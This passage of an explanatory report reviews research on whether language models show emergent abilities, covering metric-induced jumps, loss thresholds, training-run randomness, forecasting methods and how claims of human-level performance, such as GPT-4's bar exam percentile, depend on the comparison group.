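4. Raising $p$ to a power turns a gentle slope into a sharp bend, so the score can stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply, although nothing sudden has happened to the model.

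For an answer of five tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

In the middle column, the ability seems to appear suddenly, but the right-hand column shows the same models making steadily fewer mistakes. Longer answers make the jump sharper. For a ten-token answer, the chances of getting every token right are 0.1%, 11% and 60%.

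A small test can also make a weak ability look absent. A model that gets each token right 30% of the time will solve about one five-token problem in 400, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 problems. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of resolution.

They concede that the independence assumption in step 3 is false, since one mistake in a sum tends to lead to others, and they use the formula only as an approximation. Still, it can be run backwards to estimate how often GPT-3 gets a single digit right. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition as 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If every answer had four digits and each digit were one token, the accuracy per digit would be about 32%, 53% and 95%. A model that gets half the digits right has plainly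 learned something about addition, but this is hard to see from a score of 8%.

The choice of metric can explain why addition seemed to appear suddenly, but not why it improved so much faster than the prediction of ordinary text. By the same numbers, the loss on each digit, $-\ln p$, would have fallen from 0.63 to 0.056 between the last two models, a factor of eleven. Over the same range of sizes, the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues has the loss on ordinary text falling by only about 18%. Step 1 relies on that law, which describes the average loss over all text rather than the loss on addition.

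### Rescoring the same answers

If the jumps come from the metric, changing the metric should remove them even when the model's answers stay the same. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models available from OpenAI, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two examples in the prompt. When they counted only perfect answers, scores on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, the improvement looked gradual. They also generated more test problems and found that every model scored above chance even under the strict metric.

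Berti and colleagues were unconvinced that the jumps come from the metric. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 is wrong by 7,000 although only one token needs to change, so edit distance may measure resemblance to the answer more than skill at arithmetic. They also noted that the graph of above-chance scores has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% takes up no more room than a rise from 1% to 10%. The test also has the same weakness as the results it was used to challenge, because its largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next, and four points with such a gap cannot show whether a curve is smooth or broken.

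For their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues returned to BIG-Bench. If large models acquired abilities suddenly, the jumps should appear under any reasonable metric. They found signs of emergence under at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Of the cases that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% used one of two metrics: exact string match, which requires a perfect answer, and multiple-choice grade, which gives full marks if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two metrics, because popular metrics would account for most of the cases anyway. The researchers also rescored the multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown jumps, using how much probability the model gave to each option, and the jumps disappeared.

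In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce sudden abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cut-off, an "ability to reconstruct images" appeared abruptly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed the same pattern when the researchers gave credit only for getting several in a row right. These results leave little doubt that a metric can create a jump by itself, but they don't show how many of the jumps in language models arose that way.

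Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages. In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer went further, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Later evidence counts against this stronger claim.

### Beneath a flat score

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. In an appendix, they looked at six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA models below about 27 billion parameters scored near chance. On all six, the loss on the correct answer improved across those small models while the score stayed flat. They accepted that a strict metric can mask gradual progress. But on the three tasks that required writing an answer, the loss curve also had an "elbow", where the improvement changed pace at about the scale where the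 score began to rise sharply. Wei later defended the idea of emergence in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, where he pointed out that the loss on one of these three tasks, transcribing words from the International Phonetic Alphabet, has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend.

The appendix also reports results for metrics that give partial credit for written answers, and the jumps remained. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, can fall sharply when the error rate per token rises only slightly, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations. Both metrics score an answer by the words and phrases it shares with a reference answer. A partial-credit metric can therefore still make gradual improvement look like a jump, a problem that does not affect the kink in the loss.

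Jumps on classification tasks are harder to explain with the mirage argument. Choosing between options A, B, C and D takes one token, so the $p^n$ calculation, which relies on several tokens all having to be correct, doesn't apply. Wei and colleagues pointed out that several of their cases, including MMLU and Word in Context, are of this kind. For these tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues instead pointed to the cut-off in the multiple-choice grade metric. If the probability of the right option rises from 0.49 to 0.51 on a two-option question, the grade jumps from zero to one.

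Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) illustrates how steady improvement can produce a sudden jump in a pass/fail score with the example of an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump rises a little every week, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to near certainty within a short period. A test, however, has many questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* writes the score as the probability that a hidden continuous quantity exceeds a threshold, so the shape of the score curve depends on how that quantity varies from question to question. If the questions differ a lot in difficulty, models start passing them at different scales, and the average rises gradually. The threshold produces a jump in the average only if models start passing many questions at about the same scale, and that would itself need explaining.

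Smooth metrics such as loss can also mislead. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that loss on the wrong options fell along with loss on the right one. The two separated only at a certain scale, which was where accuracy rose. A model can get better at predicting the kind of text that appears as an answer without getting better at choosing between the answers, and the smooth curve on these tasks partly measured that first kind of improvement.

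### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, addressed the problem of sparse model sizes by testing models throughout training. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested a saved copy of each about every 43 billion tokens. They also did 28 smaller training runs from scratch. All the models used the same mixture of text and nearly the same design, so they could plot test scores against loss regardless of model size.

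The points for different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained long enough to reach a given loss did as well as a larger one that had reached it sooner. On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of school maths problems in English, and the Chinese translation of those problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Du and colleagues suspected that these tests improved later because they were harder, since scores on a reading comprehension test with the same multiple-choice format as MMLU and C-Eval improved from the start.

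Du and colleagues then repeated the analysis of the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option stayed flat and began to rise at the same point as accuracy. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear, improved earlier, but Du and colleagues explain that this can happen without any gain in ability. The score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. On a four-option test, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A averages 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, though neither does better than guessing. A family of models could therefore improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less overconfident. In the experiments, the Brier score fell below 0.75 only after the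 loss had fallen below the threshold. Du and colleagues believe that the same happened with LaMDA, where by their reading only the largest model beat the guessing baseline.

This is good evidence that, on some tests, models improve at predicting text for a while without improving at the task. It is weaker evidence for a jump, because scores climbed gradually past the threshold. Du and colleagues tested continuous metrics only on the two exams, so the maths results still come from counting only fully correct answers. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to their mix of text and way of splitting it into tokens, and losses from differently trained models are not directly comparable.

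They proposed a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if it is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. This helps explain why the size thresholds move. When the amount of text is fixed, bigger models reach a lower loss, so a threshold in loss looks like a threshold in size. More or better text also lowers the loss, so a smaller model can reach the threshold. Chinchilla passed the MMLU threshold at 70 billion parameters and Gopher at 280 billion, on about the same compute, and Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA later outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the same exam. But loss does not fully predict ability. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models with the same perplexity performed very differently on later tasks after a shift in the kind of text.

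The survey also describes an experiment in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and tested whether models had memorised the facts in them. Below a certain model size, or below a certain share of biographies in the mixture, the models learned almost none of the facts, even when each had appeared thousands of times. The change was sharp even in the loss on the biographies, which is a continuous measure. Gu and colleagues explain it by limited capacity: a model that cannot fit everything does best to use its parameters for the web text and leave the biographies out. Overall loss fell smoothly while one kind of knowledge changed suddenly, and step 1 of the mirage argument depends on this not happening.

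Evidence on the other side comes from Sun and Wang, who analysed two sets of publicly ranked models, 1,186 in one and 4,569 in the other. On none of twelve benchmarks did they find the flat line followed by a sharp rise, and on several the gains from size levelled off or reversed. But these were models from many developers, trained on different data in different ways. If each family has its own threshold, pooling thousands of models would blur them into a slope. What the study does show is that size alone, across the models people actually use, rarely marks a clean boundary between having an ability and lacking it. (Zhao and colleagues have since traced some of the disagreement to chance differences between training runs.)

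*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but cannot explain all of them. That seems right. The mirage argument is strongest for tasks with long answers marked all or nothing, such as arithmetic, and weakest for knowledge and multiple-choice exams, where thresholds still appear under continuous metrics.

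### Sudden change during one training run

Wei and colleagues' 2022 claim was about finished models of different sizes. Much of the evidence that Barez and colleagues cite comes instead from research that follows a single model through training to see whether it changes abruptly. People use "emergence" and "phase transition" for both, so they can easily quote findings about one as findings about the other.

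An ability can appear suddenly during training without being emergent by the definition of Wei and colleagues, which requires that smaller models lack it. One example is the copying done by induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, these heads formed within a short window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The models' use of earlier context improved sharply in the same window, while the overall loss curve had only a small bump. Small models form induction heads too, so the ability does not meet the definition.

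The most striking case is grokking. A small network learning arithmetic on remainders (such as 9 + 7 = 4 on a twelve-hour clock) soon memorises every training example but does little better than chance on new problems. After much more training, its accuracy on new problems rises steeply. Nanda and colleagues worked out the method the trained network used and found that it had been developing gradually while accuracy on new problems was still low. The jump came when the method was complete and training removed the memorised answers. Barez and colleagues add that nobody has shown that the numerical findings from grokking apply to the training of large language models, which see most of their text only once or a few times.

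Even a jump that appears under every metric need not mean that anything inside the network changed suddenly. In a controlled setting, Singh and colleagues found that many attention heads gradually took on the copying behaviour, and their contributions added up to an abrupt improvement in the network's performance.

Several studies have looked for such changes with continuous measures to rule out the mirage explanation. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked word length, vocabulary and other language statistics during the training of small models, and found that several shifted at the same time. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes "mode-hopping", in which a model's performance on specially designed tests swung back and forth during training. The swings remained when the researchers measured the gap in probability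 between correct and incorrect answers, while results on ten common datasets stayed stable. A model can therefore have such an ability in one saved copy and lack it in a later one, which conflicts with the idea that an ability is permanent once it emerges.

Du and colleagues provide the best link between changes during training and changes with model size. If performance depends on loss and not on how the model reached it, then a threshold that one model crosses during training also separates small models from large ones trained on the same amount of text. This held for their twelve tests. Induction heads suggest that not every threshold separates models by size, because some may come so early in training that models of almost any size cross them.

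Berti and colleagues report an argument by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell that no curve of test scores, smooth or sharp, can establish emergence in the sense physicists use. Researchers would have to find a simpler mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour without reference to the individual parameters. The grokking work comes close to doing this for one small task, but most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not been examined this way.

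### When a nearly right answer is worthless

Even if a jump comes entirely from the metric, it may still be the jump that matters. Wei gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and 37 is no more useful for being close. The same goes for a program that fails because of one wrong character, or a proof with one false step. Windows on Theory argues more generally that a long chain of reasoning works only if every step does, so smooth improvement in single steps produces steep improvement in finished work. On this view, the strict metric is accurate, and the model becomes useful where its score rises sharply.

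Smooth progress hidden by strict marking does not explain the results on some tasks. Wei points to tests on which scores fall as models grow and then rise sharply. If the chance $p$ of getting each token right only rises with size, $p^n$ can only rise too, so a metric based on it cannot create the dip. For chain-of-thought prompting, he attributes the pattern to small models going wrong in their reasoning and doing worse than if they had answered directly, while large models reason reliably enough to benefit.

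Unlike an addition problem, a false news story has no single correct answer, and one clumsy sentence rarely ruins the rest, so it is natural to give partial credit. The argument that all-or-nothing marking makes steady improvement look like a jump therefore gives no reason to expect the ability to write such stories to appear suddenly, though how persuasiveness changes with model size has to be tested by experiment. A jump could still come from how readers judge the articles. Someone who notices one absurd detail may dismiss a whole article, so a model that makes such slips slightly less often might go from fooling almost nobody to fooling many people. Schaeffer and colleagues raised this possibility in their list of limitations, and said they knew of no studies measuring whether human judgement has such thresholds.

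## Whether new abilities can be predicted, and whether they are more than in-context learning

Wei and colleagues claimed that nobody could predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. Taken literally, this is almost true by definition. If every small model scores no better than chance, a line through their scores is flat, and extending it predicts that larger models will also score no better than chance. A forecaster needs some other evidence that the ability will appear in larger models.

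### Fine-tuning small models to forecast larger ones

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found such a sign by fine-tuning small models on the task. A fine-tuned model began to beat guessing at an earlier stage of training than the same model with a few examples in its prompt. More fine-tuning data moved the starting point earlier still. Their method runs this pattern backwards:

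1. Take saved copies of a small model from different points in its training, and note the loss of each.
2. Fine-tune every copy on the task several times, with different amounts of data.
3. For each amount of data, find the loss at which scores start to rise.
4. Extend the trend down to the handful of examples that would go into a prompt. The result is the loss at which a merely prompted model should start to succeed.

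In symbols, with $L$ for the model's loss and $D$ for the number of fine-tuning examples,

$$\text{score} = B + A\,\max\big(T(D) - L,\; 0\big), \qquad T(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + c$$

The score stays at its floor $B$ until the loss falls to the threshold $T(D)$, then climbs in a straight line. The other letters are constants fitted to the data.

The researchers used OpenLLaMA, a family of open-weight models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The four tests were MMLU (the 57-subject exam), GSM8K (a set of school maths problems), questions about everyday knowledge, and judgements of whether a sentence is grammatical. When prompted, the 3-billion-parameter model did no better, or barely better, than guessing on all four. The researchers fitted the formula to this model and checked the forecasts against the two larger ones. On every test, the predicted threshold was well within 0.1 of the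 true one, measured in loss.

They tested how far ahead the method works by leaving out the better-trained copies of the small model. They could then forecast the threshold on MMLU and the maths problems from models with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it, but the other two tests required models with about half. They counted a forecast as correct if it was within 0.1 of the true loss, which is a generous margin. Lowering a loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes nearly three times the compute, according to the exponent of Kaplan and colleagues, so the permitted error on those two tests was larger than the roughly twofold gap in compute being forecast.

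A fourfold increase in compute is also small in this field. The largest GPT-3 model took about 13 times the compute of the next largest, and three-digit addition appeared between the two, so the method would not have reached far enough to predict it. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which extended a thousand times ahead in compute but covered tasks on which smaller models had already begun to improve. They also made a forecast for a set of difficult programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them, and they predicted that the ability would appear at around 325 billion parameters. Meta released no Llama 2 model of that size, so the forecast has not been tested.

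### Forecasting one score from others

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the scores of existing models instead of training new ones. It covers 77 public base models from 21 families, scored on standard tests in areas such as knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so principal component analysis, a statistical technique, can reduce the scores to a few underlying quantities. Three of these accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first, roughly a weighted average of every test, accounted for nearly 80%. The second gave more weight to mathematics and code, and the third to programming.

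Within a family, these quantities rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much ability they got for their compute, which is why a plot of everybody's scores against compute looks so messy. For a new task, the researchers fitted

$$\text{error} \approx \sigma(\beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha)$$

where $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are a model's three quantities and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. An S-curve is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so anyone who samples it at four or five widely spaced points will probably see a jump.

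Ruan and colleagues tried this on four tasks from the original list of emergent abilities: subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the last two, they fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and predicted the scores of 30 stronger models. Too many of the 47 already had nearly perfect scores on arithmetic, so for those tasks the researchers cut the compute limit to a quarter. The predictions were accurate on all four tasks, and much better than predictions from compute alone. The researchers published their fitted curves in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The predictions were still accurate.

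This is strong evidence that some well-known jumps in ability were smooth improvements measured at too few points. It is weaker evidence that abilities can be predicted in advance, because the method requires the stronger model's results on standard tests. The researchers could use weaker models' results, together with GPT-4's own results in mathematics and programming, to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. Before GPT-4 existed, they would first have had to guess its mathematics and programming results. The method also requires some weaker models that have begun to do slightly better than chance, a requirement Snell and colleagues set out to avoid.

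Average scores can also hide trends that help predict new abilities. Berti and colleagues describe work by Wu and Lo, who sorted the questions in a test by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. The two patterns cancelled out for a while, so the average looked flat until both turned upwards. Fitting easy and hard questions separately gave better forecasts than fitting a single S-curve. But Wu and Lo worked mainly with multiple-choice tests, and they needed past results to tell which questions were hard.

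### The luck of a training run

All these methods assume that a model of a given size and loss has a definite score to predict. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that this assumption can fail. Each training run has a random seed, a number that fixes the starting parameters and the order of the training data. Researchers who study scale usually train one model per size, so they can't see whether another seed would have led to a different score.

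Zhao's group trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a cluster that could handle the longer sums and a cluster that failed, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful runs and their average score mostly rose gradually. The most common score jumped because at some size the successful cluster became the larger one.

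Suppose that successful training runs score 80% and failed ones 5%, and that the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average scores are then 20%, 35%, 50% and 65%. A laboratory that trains only one model per size will see only scores of 5% or 80%, and the size at which its scores jump will depend partly on chance. In one of their experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that some random seeds gave a sharp jump and others nearly a straight line, with the same data and settings.

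The researchers could not afford to train large models hundreds of times, so they approximated this by retraining part of an existing one. They took Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, replaced part of its last layers with random numbers, and continued training on mixtures of news and exam questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. With 10% exam questions, the runs of the half-billion-parameter version fell into two clusters on the multiple-choice test MMLU, one near zero and the other at 25% or higher. Guessing earns 25%, so the models near zero had not learned to answer with one of the four letters. A version three times the size scored about 25% or higher in every run.

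The clusters remained when performance was measured by loss instead of accuracy, so the choice of metric does not explain them. This complicates both sides of the dispute over metrics, because a single model either has the ability or lacks it, yet the probability of having it can change smoothly. There also seems to be a minimum size. No one-layer network learned the longer sums, and successes appeared quite suddenly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. It is uncertain whether luck matters as much for the largest models, since in these experiments the successful cluster came to include most runs as size grew.

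Chance also affects when an ability appears within a training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed Pythia, a family of research models, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. Abilities appeared abruptly and at unpredictable moments, when a model learned the attention patterns that the task relied on. This suggests that looking inside a model might give early warning of new abilities, though these models are tiny by current standards. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) takes a more abstract approach, defining emergent intelligence as the behaviour a model approaches as its data, size and training steps grow without limit, and scaling laws as the speed of that approach. It derives conditions for such a limit to exist but does not forecast any particular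 ability.

If the random seed affects whether a model acquires an ability, forecasts should be probabilities. A developer training one very large model might be told that it has a 70% chance of acquiring some ability, and would find out whether it did only by testing it.

### Whether in-context learning explains everything

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) questioned forecasters' assumption that each ability is a separate thing to forecast. Most of the evidence for emergent abilities came from few-shot prompts or from models that developers had tuned to follow instructions. Larger models make better use of the examples in a prompt, so a rising score on a reasoning test might show only that a model has become better at using examples, not that it has learned to reason.

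To test whether new abilities are more than in-context learning, Lu and colleagues removed the examples and tested models without instruction tuning. Berti and colleagues report that the study covered four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) and 22 tasks. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. One tested knowledge of Hinduism, which a model can recall from its training text, and the other tested grammar with made-up words. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning was essential to the abilities that looked like reasoning, and that instruction tuning improved scores without producing genuine reasoning.

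Removing examples is an imperfect control because they help a model learn a task and also show it what the user wants. Without them, GPT-3 often mistook a news story for a tweet, although it could clearly write news. A base model that fails without examples may therefore have the ability but not recognise the request. Some abilities did survive without examples. GPT-3 got about a third of its three-digit additions right from an instruction alone, far more than it would have by guessing.

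Better evidence for the importance of in-context learning comes from Elhady and colleagues, whose work Berti and colleagues also describe. They continued training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on other languages, with and without some English in the mixture. The Basque versions became equally good at predicting Basque text. But the one with English gained eight points on multiple-choice tests between 2,000 and 4,000 training steps, and the other never took off. The version without English had lost almost all its ability to learn from examples within the first 2,000 steps, before the gap in test scores was visible. (A forecast from loss alone, like that of Snell and colleagues, would have missed the difference.)

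If Lu and colleagues are right that dozens of unexpected abilities all come from in-context learning, which improves with model size, those abilities would be easier to predict. This fits the finding that a single quantity accounts for most differences between models' scores. The abilities would still be real, because a model that can do something only with examples in the prompt can still do it.

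### What instruction tuning adds

People rarely give chatbots examples, so the argument is incomplete without an explanation of how chatbots perform tasks without them. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) asked whether instruction tuning creates abilities or makes existing ones easier to use. All three had worked on the earlier study. They tuned 90 models, based on Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on instructions drawn from 37 tasks. They then compared how each tuned model performed with only an instruction to how its base model performed with examples.

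The scores of the tuned models and of the base models given examples were significantly correlated across tasks. On six BIG-Bench tasks unlike anything in the tuning data, the tuned models could solve none that the base models could not solve with examples. Tuned models did best on tasks from their tuning data, less well on related ones and worst on unfamiliar ones. The researchers also tuned some models to write their own examples before answering. When they gave those examples to the base model, its results followed the same overall pattern.

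A correlation between two sets of scores is weak evidence that the models have the same limits, because a hard task is hard for almost any model. The finding that no task was newly solved is more persuasive, but it is based on only six tasks. The result still seems plausible for this kind of tuning, though it only partly agrees with the experiments of Snell and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models succeeded where the same models had failed when given examples in the prompt. They say they don't know whether fine-tuning brought out an existing ability or sped up the learning of a new one.

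These findings don't settle the question for models trained to reason. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that language models extend patterns in their training data, that they do not make truly novel inferences, and that fears of an existential threat are overstated. But their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and they tuned it on ready-made answers. Reasoning models are also trained by reinforcement learning, in which they work through problems in their own way. Berti's survey makes a similar objection to the earlier study, and notes that OpenAI's o3, now an old model, scored 87.7% on doctoral-level science questions, more than human experts. DeepSeek's R1 even did worse with examples in the prompt. So the finding that models need examples no longer holds in general, although one could still argue that reasoning models learn from the steps they write.

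Berti's survey also describes direct evidence on how much models repeat their training text. Wang and colleagues compared the answers of Pythia models with the frequency of related phrases in the models' training text. On trivia questions, larger models followed those frequencies more closely. On translation and school maths, larger models followed them less closely, and in translation they wrote more phrases that did not occur in the training text. Larger models therefore seem to recall more when the answer is in the training text and generalise more when it isn't.

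### What physicists would ask for

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object to calling a jump in a test score "emergence". In the study of complex systems, the word means that a system has reorganised so that a shorter description of it becomes possible. To predict how water flows through a pipe, for example, an engineer needs the water's pressure and density but not the position of each molecule. A jump in a test score does not show that this kind of reorganisation has happened. They compare it to the jump in a computer program's performance when somebody writes the last loop it needs to work, which involves no emergence.

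Krakauer and colleagues ask that a claim of emergence meet at least some of five conditions: a new internal organisation that comes with size, a sharp transition between phases, compressed internal representations that the system uses, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and skills that carry over to different tasks. They require stronger evidence for language models than for water, because training adjusts every part of a model to fit an enormous body of human knowledge, and an impressive result may come from that fitting and not from a compact internal principle. One of their candidates is a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which appeared to form an internal picture of the board. They are cautious about this example too, since a later study described the picture as a large collection of rules of thumb.

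The best case in Berti's survey comes from Yang and colleagues, who studied sequences that follow a rule, such as the pattern ABA. They found that some attention heads turn the words into abstract variables, others predict the next variable, and a third group turns that variable back into a word. This mechanism appeared in models of 2 to 72 billion parameters from three families. Four GPT-2 models, all with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, lacked a robust version of it and did poorly at the task. This comes close to meeting both definitions, because the mechanism is compact and the small models lack it, though the newer models also trained on far more text.

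Not everyone accepts such a strict standard. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that these abilities are emergent because they belong to the whole network and nobody can derive them from the simple arithmetic of its parts. He cites an experiment in which changing one starting parameter by about one part in ten billion altered the trained network as much as choosing all the parameters again. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines emergence as the whole having a property its parts lack, and says nobody has established that it also requires unpredictability or sudden change. Almost anything a language model does is emergent by this definition, while very little so far meets Krakauer's.

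### Abilities nobody has tested for

Both main forecasting methods require an existing test of the task. Snell and colleagues use training examples of it, and Ruan and colleagues use weaker models' scores on it. Neither method can forecast a harmful use that nobody has thought of, because no such examples or scores exist.

Developers have the same problem with models they have already released. Users can ask a chatbot for anything in ordinary language, and its developer can test only a small sample of those requests beforehand. People may also find better ways to prompt a model later. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, made existing large models much better at maths problems, so anyone who had tested those models with ordinary prompts would have underestimated them.

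Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting misses. In the experiments by Snell and colleagues, small models scored no better than chance on exam questions when prompted, but beat chance after fine-tuning. A developer who wants to know the worst a model can do should therefore fine-tune it for the harmful task as well as prompt it. It makes little practical difference whether the fine-tuning uncovers an ability or creates it. Testing with fine-tuning is especially important for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it.

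Even if every new ability is in-context learning, a propagandist could still show a base model what to do by giving it examples of existing propaganda. OpenAI knew before it released GPT-3 that the model could write believable news articles, but Brown and colleagues had not tested every other form of falsehood. The standard benchmarks also don't measure how convincing a false article is. To forecast that for the next model, a developer would need readers' reactions to articles by enough weaker models to fit a curve.

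## What it means for a model to match or exceed humans

A good forecast of how convincing the next model will be would still not show whether it will be more convincing than a person. Companies and newspapers often answer such questions by calling a model "human level", which leaves out most of what a reader needs to know. The result can reverse depending on who the human is (an average adult, a working professional or the best in the field), what the task is (a multiple-choice exam or a week of office work), whether the person and the model had the same tools and instructions, and whether the model had to succeed once or every time.

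### The average applicant and the best rater

Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3 with people on 374 analogy problems from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In each problem, the student sees a pair of words, such as "audacious" and "boldness", and picks which of five other pairs has the same relationship (here "sanctimonious" and "hypocrisy"). College applicants averaged 57%, while random guessing would average 20%.

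GPT-3 scored 65.2% with several worked examples in the prompt, 59.1% with one and 53.7% with none, so whether it beat the average applicant depended on the prompt. Brown and colleagues consider one-shot, and sometimes zero-shot, the fairest comparison with people. By that standard, GPT-3 and the average applicant were about level. On a test of 374 questions, chance can move a score by about five points either way, and only the few-shot lead is clearly larger than that. But many applicants will have practised on old papers, which is a reason to allow the model some examples too.

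BIG-Bench compared models with both the average and the best of its human raters. If the average rater gets 60% on a test and the best gets 95%, a model that scores 75% exceeds human performance by the first standard but falls 20 points short by the second. An employer would probably want to compare the model with whoever would otherwise do the work.

Some human baselines also rest on very few people. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, and its human score of 83.7% comes from nine participants. SimpleBench used to state that people outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but that statement has since been crossed out. A two-point gap from the average of nine people is not good evidence of who was ahead.

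### Ninetieth percentile of whom

OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no explanation of that percentile in OpenAI's technical report. The researchers who ran the simulated exam mentioned in a footnote that a chart from a recent sitting put GPT-4's score, 298 out of 400, near the 90th percentile. A chart from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

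Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time takers. Compared with July takers, GPT-4's score of 298 is at about the 68th percentile. Some July takers were also repeating the exam, so Martínez used national figures to estimate how first-time takers score, and placed GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile among them.

Comparing GPT-4 with people who became lawyers means excluding those who failed the bar exam. Martínez estimates that about 62% of first-time takers scored below GPT-4, and about 31% scored below 270, the most common pass mark. So about 69 of every 100 first-time takers passed, and 31 of those 69 scored below GPT-4, which puts it at about the 45th percentile among those who passed.

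| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row, but its essays beat those of two-thirds of one group and fewer than one in six of another. Martínez also doubts the essay score because the researchers' grading departed from the official procedure in at least three ways. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 got 75.6% of answers correct, close to the original 75.7%.

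The original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). But the February group is hard to defend as a stand-in for law graduates, let alone for lawyers. GPT-4 clearly improved on GPT-3.5, which had scored at about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers.

GPT-4's score here also depended on the prompt. It got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when it was only asked to answer them, and 79.5% with a carefully written prompt that included worked examples. Those scores put it at the 48th and 82nd percentiles among people who passed.

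### Leaked questions and unsuitable tests

A model's training text may include the test questions, because many exam questions are on the web with their answers. A model that has memorised an answer gets the mark without having the skill. Researchers call this contamination, and they usually check for it by searching the training text for the test questions.

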